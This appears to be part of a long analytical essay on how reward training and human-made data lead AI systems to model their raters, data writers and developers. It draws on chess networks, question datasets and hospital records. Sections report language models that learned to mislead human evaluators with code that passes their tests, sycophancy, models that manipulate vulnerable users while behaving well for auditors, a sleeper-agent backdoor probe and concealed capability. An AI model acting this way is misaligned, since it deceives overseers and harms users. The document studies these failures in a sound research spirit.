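Here the answers correspond to organisms, with fitness $w=\exp(r/\beta)$. Training changes how common an answer is but not whether it is confident, so the transmission term is zero. Let $z$ be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one. The average fitness $\mathbb{E}[w]$ equals $Z$, which is 17.25. The average of $w\times z$ is 12.82, so the covariance is 12.82 − 0.40 × 17.25, or 5.92. Dividing by 17.25 gives 0.34, which matches the rise in the share of confident answers from 0.40 to 0.74. The same calculation for correctness gives a covariance of −2.18 and a change of −0.13.

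Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a general definition of selection. Biologists usually measure fitness by counting offspring afterwards. In RLHF, the scores fix the fitness of every answer in advance, so the equation does give a prediction. The equation also applies outside biology. Price used it for students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. If the course doesn't change their IQs, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who pass and those who enrolled. This is true even if no examiner intended to select for IQ, and raters can likewise select for confidence without intending to.

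Gardner also rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by the variance of the trait. If the starting policy never gives a confident answer, the variance is zero and no bonus for confidence can produce one. This makes precise the caveat to step 2, that selection can only keep behaviour that occurs.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the same equation as background to a model in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real capability, selection favours both. The scores in the engineers' example have this additive form, with 0.3 for any answer, 0.2 more if correct and 0.5 more if confident. The AIs in Harris's model cannot adapt their designs to how people behave, so deception can spread without any system studying its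 evaluators, just as the orchid's scent did. The paper suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgment, which amounts to an exact checker.

### Stopping short of the optimum

Real training doesn't reach $\pi^*$, because the network may be unable to represent it and developers stop when time or money runs out. The theorem about recovering scores would then hold only roughly, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on reaching the optimum.

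Shapira and colleagues derive the covariance result for RLHF in the same form as Price's selection term. Their $\beta$ runs the opposite way from the one used here. It multiplies the score instead of dividing it, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. Writing $k=1/\beta$ for this pressure, they also prove that as it increases,

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_k}(z,r).$$

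Here $\pi_k$ is the best policy at pressure $k$. Each small increase in pressure strengthens a trait if the answers from $\pi_k$ that show more of it tend to score higher. The path for the engineers' example is below.

| β | Pressure 1/β | Correct | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

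Confidence keeps rising as training gets heavier, so light training transfers some of the panel's taste and heavy training transfers more. Correctness falls and then recovers, because under strong pressure answers that are both correct and confident eventually become the most common. Stopping early is no protection, since a cautious team that stopped at a $\beta$ of 0.25 would have been near the worst point for correctness. But these results don't justify training harder, because a real reward model makes its own mistakes and strong pressure favors answers that exploit them.

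The effect can also occur without training. In best-of-N selection, the system produces N answers and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. With two answers per question, the engineers would see a correct one 55% of the time and a confident one 64% of the time. Only the ranking matters, so a panel with a tiny but consistent preference for confidence would have the same effect as one with a strong preference. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance formula for this case too, one that describes the procedure exactly, without assuming that anything has reached an optimum.

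The Price equation describes a population, but training changes the weights of a single network. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, addresses this by applying the equation to a population of possible weight settings. As the population narrows to a single setting, the covariance between weights and performance becomes the slope of performance that gradient methods follow. Frank presents this as a way of dividing up a change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't prove that any particular network ends up near $\pi^*$. But the derivation does make it less surprising that gradient training and selection push in the same direction.

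### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to endorse what its user believes, even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters in two stages. A biased panel produces a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement, and training against that reward model makes the policy agree more.

They define the panel's bias as the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it scores agreement higher on average if and only if this quantity is positive. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that it wins only 1%. It then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement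 slightly lower on average. Both the direction and the strength of the raters' preferences therefore affect the policy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that included a false belief of the user's. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

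They then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. Some connection is expected, because the same reward model supplied both the measured preference and the selection, but the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's answers predicts what happens to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

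Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this measurement. They obtained the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive answers may also be warmer or more assertive, so some of the gap could come from style. That would matter a great deal to anyone who wants to reduce sycophancy in particular, but it matters less to the argument here because a preference for warm answers is also a fact about raters.

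Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, and show that the resulting policy is the closest one to ordinary RLHF that meets this condition. In the notation used here, the penalty is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

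where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ among answers with and without the unwanted trait. The same calculation works for confidence in the engineers' example. There $m_1$ is 32.0 and $m_0$ is 7.4, so the penalty is 0.37. It brings the share of confident answers back to 0.40, and correctness now rises to 0.77 instead of falling to 0.57. That is a large gain for a small change to the scores.

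Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. A more basic difficulty for a restricted system is that someone has to know which trait to penalise. Researchers had already named sycophancy, but von Osten didn't know he was moving his head, so he could not have penalised Clever Hans for watching the movement.

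### A test with human judges

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether people themselves become easier to fool, which the formulas and reward-model scores don't show. The study used about 150 hours of human evaluation. The reading task used passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the programming task used competition-style problems with an average of 34 tests each. For each task, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

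The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct verdicts. The programmers could also run the code on their own test cases.

As in the reading task, training the model raised the evaluators' false positive rate. The programmers accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to less effort. In each of the three experiments, most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs (71%, 76% and 90%).

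The programming experiment comes closest to a restricted system. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated their evaluators' reliance on a few simple tests and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones for its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, more closely than true correctness did. Training against this simple imitation of a person produced wrong programs that real evaluators accepted. These programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

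The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the model had become good at writing programs that passed them.

Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded the model for actual correctness, which meant giving the right answer in the reading task and passing all the tests in programming. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiments. This is the comparison needed for step 3, because the two runs began from the same model, used different evaluators and ended with different behaviour.

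They also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe. An earlier team had used a similar probe to detect flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in its input. That probe scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. On the model trained by RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that selection produces unintentionally. The probe looked for signs that an output was bad, not for the evaluators' habits, so its failure is little evidence about whether the network encodes those habits. The experiment established only that the model's behaviour fits the evaluators.

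### What survives the criticism

The main doubt about these results concerns the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it couldn't check the answers. In those cases, training could reward little besides sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

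They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time with a newer language model, full passages and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues defended the setup in a reply that the critics published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to read a long document. The second point is less convincing because the original paper didn't mention it and because a reader short of time still sees some of the passage.

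The criticism weakens the case for a large effect much more than it weakens step 3. By the critics' own account, the policy adapted to a judge that couldn't check quotations against the source, so the limits on what the judge could see helped shape the policy's behaviour. When the judge could see the passage, scores and correctness rose together, as the covariance formula predicts. This result also supports the sceptic's point that ratings from a well-informed judge can mostly track quality.

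In one check, the critics restored the problems with missing context but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result must therefore have depended on the older model or how it was prompted, as well as on what the judge could see.

The programming result is better supported. There too, the software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. The reward came from actually running tests, and the model exploited a real weakness in the evaluators.

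### Ratings from users

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern of rising approval and worsening content as Wen, in a separate setup with a different kind of feedback. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect rating of 5, a 48% increase over the baseline. On a marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) also became more common.

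In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative behaviour. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them. They behaved properly with everyone else, so an auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

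The optimal-policy formula explains how this can happen. Training finds a separate optimum for each input, so if a conversation reveals that the user is vulnerable, the scores for that input are the vulnerable user's. This can happen even when vulnerable users are rare, because the other 98% of ratings apply to other inputs. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect in real products is uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on the users being simulated.

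Unlike the orchid, the models responded to differences between individual people, as Hans did, so something in their internal activity must have distinguished one kind of user from the other. That distinction may have relied on nothing more than a few telltale phrases, which were available because the input included the user's words. A frame model without such cues would learn only the average taste of its panel.

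## How human-made data carries its makers into a narrow domain

A system can adjust to individual people only if its input contains cues to what they are like. Data made by people is often full of such cues, even unintentional ones. Suppose the developers of the frame model stop using raters and instead train a network on old bridge drawings. The network is given the first half of a drawing and has to predict the rest. A program scores the prediction by comparing it with the original, so nobody's opinion affects the score. But the rest of the drawing depends on the engineer as well as the river, and the first half may reveal what kind of engineer drew it.

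### Why prediction rewards inferring the maker

Developers usually score predictions by cross-entropy, which also measures error in probes. The network assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next. The error is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and close to 0 if it was nearly 1.

Suppose Anna played half the games in a chess collection and Boris the other half, and the records leave out their names. Several times in each game, the player has to either capture a piece or retreat. Anna captures 90% of the time and Boris 10%. A network that treats all the games alike can do no better than predict a 50% chance of each option, so its average error is 1 bit per choice. If the records included names, the error could fall to 0.47 bits.

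The earlier choices in a game can partly replace the missing name. After one capture, there is a 90% chance that the player is Anna, so the chance of another capture is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. In general, the best possible prediction is

$$P(x\mid h)=\sum_m P(m\mid h)\,P(x\mid m,h),$$

where $x$ is the next choice, $h$ is the game so far and $m$ is the player. The first factor is an estimate of who is playing, and the second is how likely that player is to make the choice. The more of the game the network has seen, the better it can do:

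| What the network has to go on | Lowest average error (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| One earlier choice | 0.68 |
| Two earlier choices | 0.59 |
| Three earlier choices | 0.53 |
| The player's name | 0.47 |

At any point in the game, the name is still worth

$$I(x;m\mid h)=H(x\mid h)-H(x\mid m,h)$$

bits. That is 0.53 bits at the start and only 0.06 after three choices, because by then the player has mostly given himself or herself away. Training therefore rewards a network for inferring the maker, although the score concerns only moves.

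This works only if the makers differ and leave cues. If Anna and Boris both captured 60% of the time, knowing which of them was playing would not help the network predict captures, and on the first choice of a game the network has no cues. A real network may also fail to learn a distinction that would reduce its error only slightly if it can reduce its error more by using the same weights for something else.

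The network could predict moves from the rule that captures tend to follow captures, without separately representing Anna or Boris. For the best prediction, it would need only a running count of captures minus retreats, because each capture multiplies the odds that Anna is playing by 9 and each retreat divides them by 9. As long as the players differ in only one habit, that count is equivalent to an estimate of who is playing.

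A rule about captures and an estimate of the player lead to different predictions when players differ in several habits. If Anna captures early and castles late, an early capture should make late castling more likely, but a rule about captures alone would miss this. A network could learn a separate rule for every pair of habits, but ten habits make 45 pairs. A single estimate of the player, updated by each habit and used to predict all of them, would be more compact. A network is therefore likely to learn such an estimate, though this doesn't prove that any given network has one.

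### Player skill in chess transcripts

Karvonen's chess networks are close to a real version of this example. Karvonen trained them only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. A transcript is a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks' vocabulary was the 32 characters needed to write one. They started from random weights, without the rules of chess or any information about who was playing.

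The larger network, which has 50 million weights, makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the standard chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, which has an Elo rating of about 1300 (stronger players have higher ratings). By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games still matched any training game, so memorised games can't explain the network's play.

The skill probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It had some success even on an untrained network, so the transcripts must contain a fair amount of information about skill. Training the network raised the probe's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Karvonen had first tried to predict exact ratings. That probe was off by an average of 150 rating points, compared with 215 for the untrained network, but most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method would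 have a fairly small error.

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen took its average internal activity over 2,000 games between stronger players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weaker ones. The result is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to skill. Karvonen then added it to the network's activity or subtracted it while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish. In a second version, each game began with 20 random moves. The larger network's win rates, counting a draw as half a win, were:

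| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network still made legal moves over 98% of the time under these changes, so subtracting skill didn't simply break it. Adding skill made little difference in games that began from the standard position, perhaps because the average training game was rated 1690, which is above the network's ability.

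The second row, where the win rate is only 16.7%, is more informative. Karvonen attributes this low rate to the 20 random moves, which look like the work of weak players and so lead the network to predict more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding skill recovered a good part of the lost strength. The win rates are better evidence than the probe's result, because the probe had only two labels and had to give one of them to every random game.

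If the explanation is right, the network mistakenly attributed those moves to a weak player, when nobody had chosen them. Unlike the key, then, the network can be wrong about what it fits.

The networks therefore reach fit, encoding and use, but not statement, since they can write only chess notation. Their model of people is tacit, and it formed in a very narrow domain without any human ratings of outputs. As far as the experiments show, it only places players on a scale of strength.

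Random data gives a useful contrast. Karvonen was extending earlier work in which another team trained a network on Othello games that a program had sampled at random from all possible games. That network also learned to play legal moves, and researchers could read the state of the board from its activity and alter it. But such games have no player to infer. They all come from the same random procedure, so nothing in the earlier moves indicates what kind of player will make the next one. A network can evidently learn the structure of a game without learning about people, although random games teach it which moves are legal and not which are good. (Games that another AI writes, or that a system plays against itself, raise separate questions about what that AI learned from.)

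### Knowledge that weak play conceals

In Karvonen's larger network, probes for the board were accurate by layer 12 of 16, while the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of plausible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate influences which move it selects near the final layer. If so, a network that plays like a beginner may still contain the information needed to play well.

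*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves human chess players of a given rating make, including their mistakes. Its input is a position and both players' rating categories, which range from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Maia-2 therefore doesn't have to infer the players' strength, but it had to learn how players of different strengths differ.

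The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a given piece is under threat. In 93.6% of the positions, the move predicted for the lowest rating failed to deal with at least one of these concepts and the move predicted for higher ratings succeeded.

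When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave the queen undefended, its internal activity still represents the threat to the queen. The probes' average accuracy stayed near 96% at every rating, and the accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point. Probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. The probes should have done worse at low ratings if Maia-2 imitated beginners by losing track of threats.

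Jiao and colleagues next tried to recover the better moves. They froze all of the network except its output layer, which converts the final internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the weights. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained this layer on the best moves. On new positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% at the lowest rating settings (below 1200), but only from 89.4% to 91.2% at settings of 1800 to 1999.

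A new output layer trained for one concept generally did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, which suggests that the layers had not simply learned to play better chess. Layers trained only on activity from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest, so they had probably not just learned to correct beginners' activity. In a third test, the researchers left every weight unchanged and amplified features of the internal activity that were associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

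The 82.8% is weak evidence of general playing strength, because the researchers had selected positions that Maia-2 solves when its rating is high enough. The results also don't show where the network normally adjusts its play, since the ratings enter at an earlier stage and the original output layer is the same for all of them. Jiao and colleagues caution that they have not shown that language models work this way, or that weak output reflects deliberate concealment.

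They do show that a network can know much more than its behaviour under one setting reveals. Karvonen's network had a similar gap, although nobody had given it a rating. Testing it only on positions that began with random moves would have made it look much weaker than it was, because its own low estimate of the players' skill made it play worse.

The same could happen with knowledge about people. A network that always played the best move might still encode the move a beginner would prefer, and its games would not reveal this. Neither experiment tested this possibility. Anyone who wanted to certify that a restricted system contained no model of people would need to examine its internals, because the system could produce good technical output with or without one.

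### Writers of science questions

Chess data is entirely about the players' choices, but a science dataset isn't supposed to depend on who wrote it. Developers often pay a small group of workers, known as annotators, to write thousands of questions and answers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets made this way. The closest to a restricted domain is OpenBookQA, for which 84 annotators wrote multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts they were given. One annotator wrote 24% of the questions.

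The researchers first gave a language model each question along with the identity of the annotator who wrote it. The model's accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. An identity code contains no science, so the improvement must have come from the annotators' habits, perhaps in how they phrased wrong answers. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, though that gain could plausibly be due to chance. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%.

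Next they removed the codes and trained the model to recognise each dataset's five most productive annotators from the text alone. They scored it by F1, which reaches its maximum of 1 only if the model finds all of an annotator's examples and attributes no one else's to that annotator. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's annotators, 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most productive annotator, and below 0.5 for MNLI's annotators.

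In the third experiment, which gave the strongest reason to doubt the models' test scores, Geva and colleagues tested the models on questions from annotators whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of new annotators. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half the cases.

To test whether new annotators just write harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of the questions by each of the most productive annotators from the test set into training, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, though a few examples shouldn't have helped much if the questions were simply hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has 380 annotators and over 400,000 examples, with the work spread more evenly,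 so a narrow group of writers seems to make the problem worse.

This is awkward for restricted systems because narrowing the subject can also leave fewer people able to write about it. Geva and colleagues recommend that test questions come from different annotators than training questions. That would show how much a system depends on the writers it was trained on, but it wouldn't remove the dependence.

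### Orders, blood tests and ink

Even laboratory results, which look more impersonal, can carry information about the people who requested them. A machine counts white blood cells the same way whoever asked for the count, but the time of the request can reveal why they asked.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used laboratory data from 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals to predict which of them would be alive three years later. Of the patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 p.m. did better even when their counts were abnormal, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

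The interval between tests had a similar effect. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, 78.9% survived, compared with over 95% of those with an abnormal count at least a year after their last. Doctors rarely repeat a test within a day unless they think something is wrong.

Agniel and colleagues compared how well the timing of a test order and the test's result predicted survival. The timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests compared. Whether a doctor had ordered a test at all was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. In most of these cases, patients whose doctors had ordered the test were less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, including some used in routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

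The timing of a test depends on more than a doctor's worry. Early-morning tests are more common among hospital inpatients, which explains part of the association between the hour of a test and survival. Clinic timetables and laboratory staffing may explain more of it. Still, training a system on these records to learn physiology would strongly favor learning what doctors do when they are concerned.

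BEACON, a model that the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern uses to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure, appears to have done so. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded its predictions for 212 patients. For the hours before patients' circulation failed, they compared BEACON's risk scores with the time since the last test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The average score was 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, although patients were about to deteriorate in both cases.

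Noori and colleagues conclude that BEACON partly uses recent testing as a proxy for clinical concern. A doctor reassured by a low score may therefore be learning little more than that no colleague has been worried lately. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits applies here in reverse, because doctors want BEACON to be an independent check on their judgment, but its score partly reflects that judgment.

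An earlier check during development simulated regular testing and found only a small bias. It missed most of the effect because it left out moments when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when old results become a problem. There may also be a feedback loop in which alarms prompt new tests and recent tests raise the score, leading to more alarms. In the four hours after a BEACON alarm, the chance of a new lactate test was 74%, compared with 60% at other times. But as Noori and colleagues say, doctors might have independently noticed the same decline that triggered the alarm.

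In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model trains on information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. A test order is available when the model makes its prediction, but a hospital may want a warning earlier, before any doctor is suspicious enough to order the test.

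They cite an evaluation of an early model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Its AUROC was 0.62, meaning that 62% of the time it gave a higher score to a patient who went on to develop sepsis than to one who didn't. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the fall could be due to the exclusion changing which patients and moments were compared, as Yang and colleagues point out for comparisons of this kind.

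An updated version of the sepsis model hardly depended on such signs. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 overall and 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first relevant order. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even from the same company.

Most of the signal also remains in a study of cancer data. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a network on nearly 2.8 million laboratory measurements to predict complications over two years. They then excluded complications recorded soon after the measurements, in case the tests were part of the diagnosis. With a 90-day gap, the AUROC for death fell from 0.697 to 0.696, and for the other groups of complications it fell by between 0.030 and 0.062. This is good evidence that the network learned some physiology. The gap doesn't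 entirely remove the doctors' influence, because each day with a test is a separate item in the network's input, which shows how often a patient was tested, and a doctor can be concerned about a patient for longer than 90 days.

Deleting the orders from the input wouldn't be enough either. Yang and colleagues observe that suspicion can also lead staff to take more physiological measurements. They add that human judgment may help define the outcome itself, for example when a dataset dates an infection by the first antibiotic. The frame model could have the same problem if its records of cracked beams came only from bridges an inspector had chosen to visit.

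Human judgment can even be visible in a photograph. Surgeons sometimes mark suspicious moles with violet ink, which may then appear in images of the skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test in which the ink caused errors in a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. If suspicious moles are more likely to be marked, a classifier can improve its training score by learning to detect the ink.

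### Shortcuts and models of people

A critic could accept all these findings but deny that they involve models of people. Machine-learning researchers call a cue a "shortcut" if it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the system to learn. On the critic's view, the classifier has learned about ink, BEACON about the age of a blood test, and the science model about phrasing. Calling any of this a human model would only make a familiar engineering problem sound more mysterious.

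The two descriptions are compatible, though. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with anyone's judgment. If one clinic saw more melanomas and also had an unusual camera, a classifier could learn to recognise the camera. Ink, however, predicts melanoma only because surgeons mark the moles they find suspicious. A classifier that relies on ink is using information about how people judge, and so has a human model in the broad sense. That is enough to undermine an audit, because if a surgeon marked a mole and then asked the classifier for a second opinion, the answer would partly reflect the surgeon's own suspicion.

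The critic's case is stronger on what the system represents internally. The classifier's behaviour fits the surgeons' suspicions, but its internal variable probably tracks violet patches, much as Clever Hans responded to upward movement. If surgeons switched to green ink, the classifier would presumably lose the cue, whereas a system that represented suspicion might still detect it from other signs. Agniel and colleagues used statistical models too simple for the question of internal representation to arise, so their finding also supports only a claim about fit.

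BEACON is harder to classify. Its score falls as the last blood test gets older, but the researchers observed this without changing anything inside the model, so fit is the safest classification until someone checks further. A good way to check would be to study BEACON on a ward that switched to automatic blood tests every six hours. The age of a test would then no longer reflect doctors' concern, so a system that represented concern should stop relying on it, while one that had learned only to associate old tests with healthy patients would keep using it.

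In the annotator experiments, Geva and colleagues retrained the network to recognise writers from their text. Its success shows that the text identifies its writers, but leaves open whether a network trained only to answer questions encodes them. Researchers would need to run the tests for encoding and use on the question-answering network itself to find out. The network's poor performance on new writers establishes fit for OpenBookQA, but MNLI provides only weak support.

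Maia-2 gets its information about the player from a rating that the user supplies, so finding that rating inside the network would be no surprise. It learned the rating's effect from data, including which threats weaker players tend to miss. When the researchers changed the rating but kept the position and weights the same, the predicted move changed. That result comes close to meeting the test for use. "Shortcut" seems the wrong word here, because the information concerns how people err and the developers built the network to learn it.

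Karvonen's skill direction is the best candidate for an unintended model of people. The critic could still say that it measures only the quality of the moves so far. This objection has some support, since random moves with no player behind them had the same effect as bad play. But the skill direction draws on many kinds of moves and affects choices in positions the network has never seen, whereas ink is a single cue with a single use. One test would be to give the network a masterly game with one terrible blunder. A sharp drop in measured skill after the blunder would suggest that the direction tracks recent moves, since an estimate of the player should hardly change.

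## How developers' choices among versions act as selection

Suppose the developers of the frame model train it from random weights on physics simulations, without raters or old drawings, and a program scores each frame by whether it carries its load. Engineers still inspect the results, and if a version produces a strange-looking lattice, they debug and retrain the model until they have a version they are willing to release.

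In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this selection outer-loop optimisation, and acknowledge that it also affects systems without human models. Whenever reviewers reject a design that looks flawed and the team debugs the system, the process shifts towards designs that pass review, including bad ones. They argue that this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside training, and so less worrying, because training applies pressure much more often.

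### Retrying until the reviewers approve

In the earlier transit example, reviewers approved 90% of sound designs and 20% of unsound ones. Suppose a system produces only unsound designs. Reviewers would approve a single version 20% of the time. If the team can submit ten versions, and the reviewers judge each independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A system that produces only sound designs is almost certain to pass at least once in ten attempts. The good system is therefore 4.5 times as likely as the bad one to pass if each has one attempt, but only about 1.1 times as likely to pass at least once if each has ten.

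Retrying doesn't by itself make an approved design less likely to be sound. If half of all versions are sound and the team draws each one independently, an approved version has an 82% chance of being sound however many rejections came before it. That chance depends on what the team changes between attempts. If the team finds the cause of a flaw, it will produce more sound versions, but if it repairs only what the reviewers noticed, it will produce unsound versions that pass more than 20% of the time. Developers who can't see inside a network will often have trouble telling which of these they have done.

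### Counting bits

Information theory offers a way to test the claim that the outer loop is weaker. Let $V$ be the $k$ versions a team can choose from, $C$ the version it chooses, and $D$ everything about the developers that influences the choice. The choice then conveys

$$I(C;D\mid V)=H(C\mid V)-H(C\mid D,V)\le H(C\mid V)\le \log_2 k$$

bits about the developers. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one thing out of eight. Ten such rounds convey at most 30.

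The other channels have limits too. A comparison between two outputs has two possible results, so it conveys at most 1 bit. Each character in Karvonen's chess transcripts comes from a set of 32, so it conveys at most 5 bits.

| Channel | Example | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among versions | Ten rounds of eight versions | 30 |
| Ratings | A million comparisons of two outputs | 1,000,000 |
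| Human-made data | 16 million transcripts, if each has 300 characters | 24,000,000,000 |

People usually reveal much less than this about themselves. If only one of eight frames stands up, every competent team chooses it, and the choice conveys nothing about the team. If someone who knew only the frames could predict 90% of the raters' verdicts, each verdict would convey at most 0.47 bits about the raters. Most of a chess transcript follows from the rules and the position rather than from the players. But the gap between 30 and a million is so large that Kumar and Garrabrant's ranking should hold unless the ratings depend on almost nothing but quality.

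The 30-bit limit covers only the choices among versions, but the outer loop also includes debugging. An engineer who dislikes the lattice might add a rule that penalises joints where many beams meet. A rule of 80 characters, written in an alphabet of 32, could convey up to 400 bits, more than ten times as much as all the choices together. Developers also decide which simulations to run and what the program should score. A fair count for the outer loop has to include everything the developers type because of what they saw, and few teams record this.

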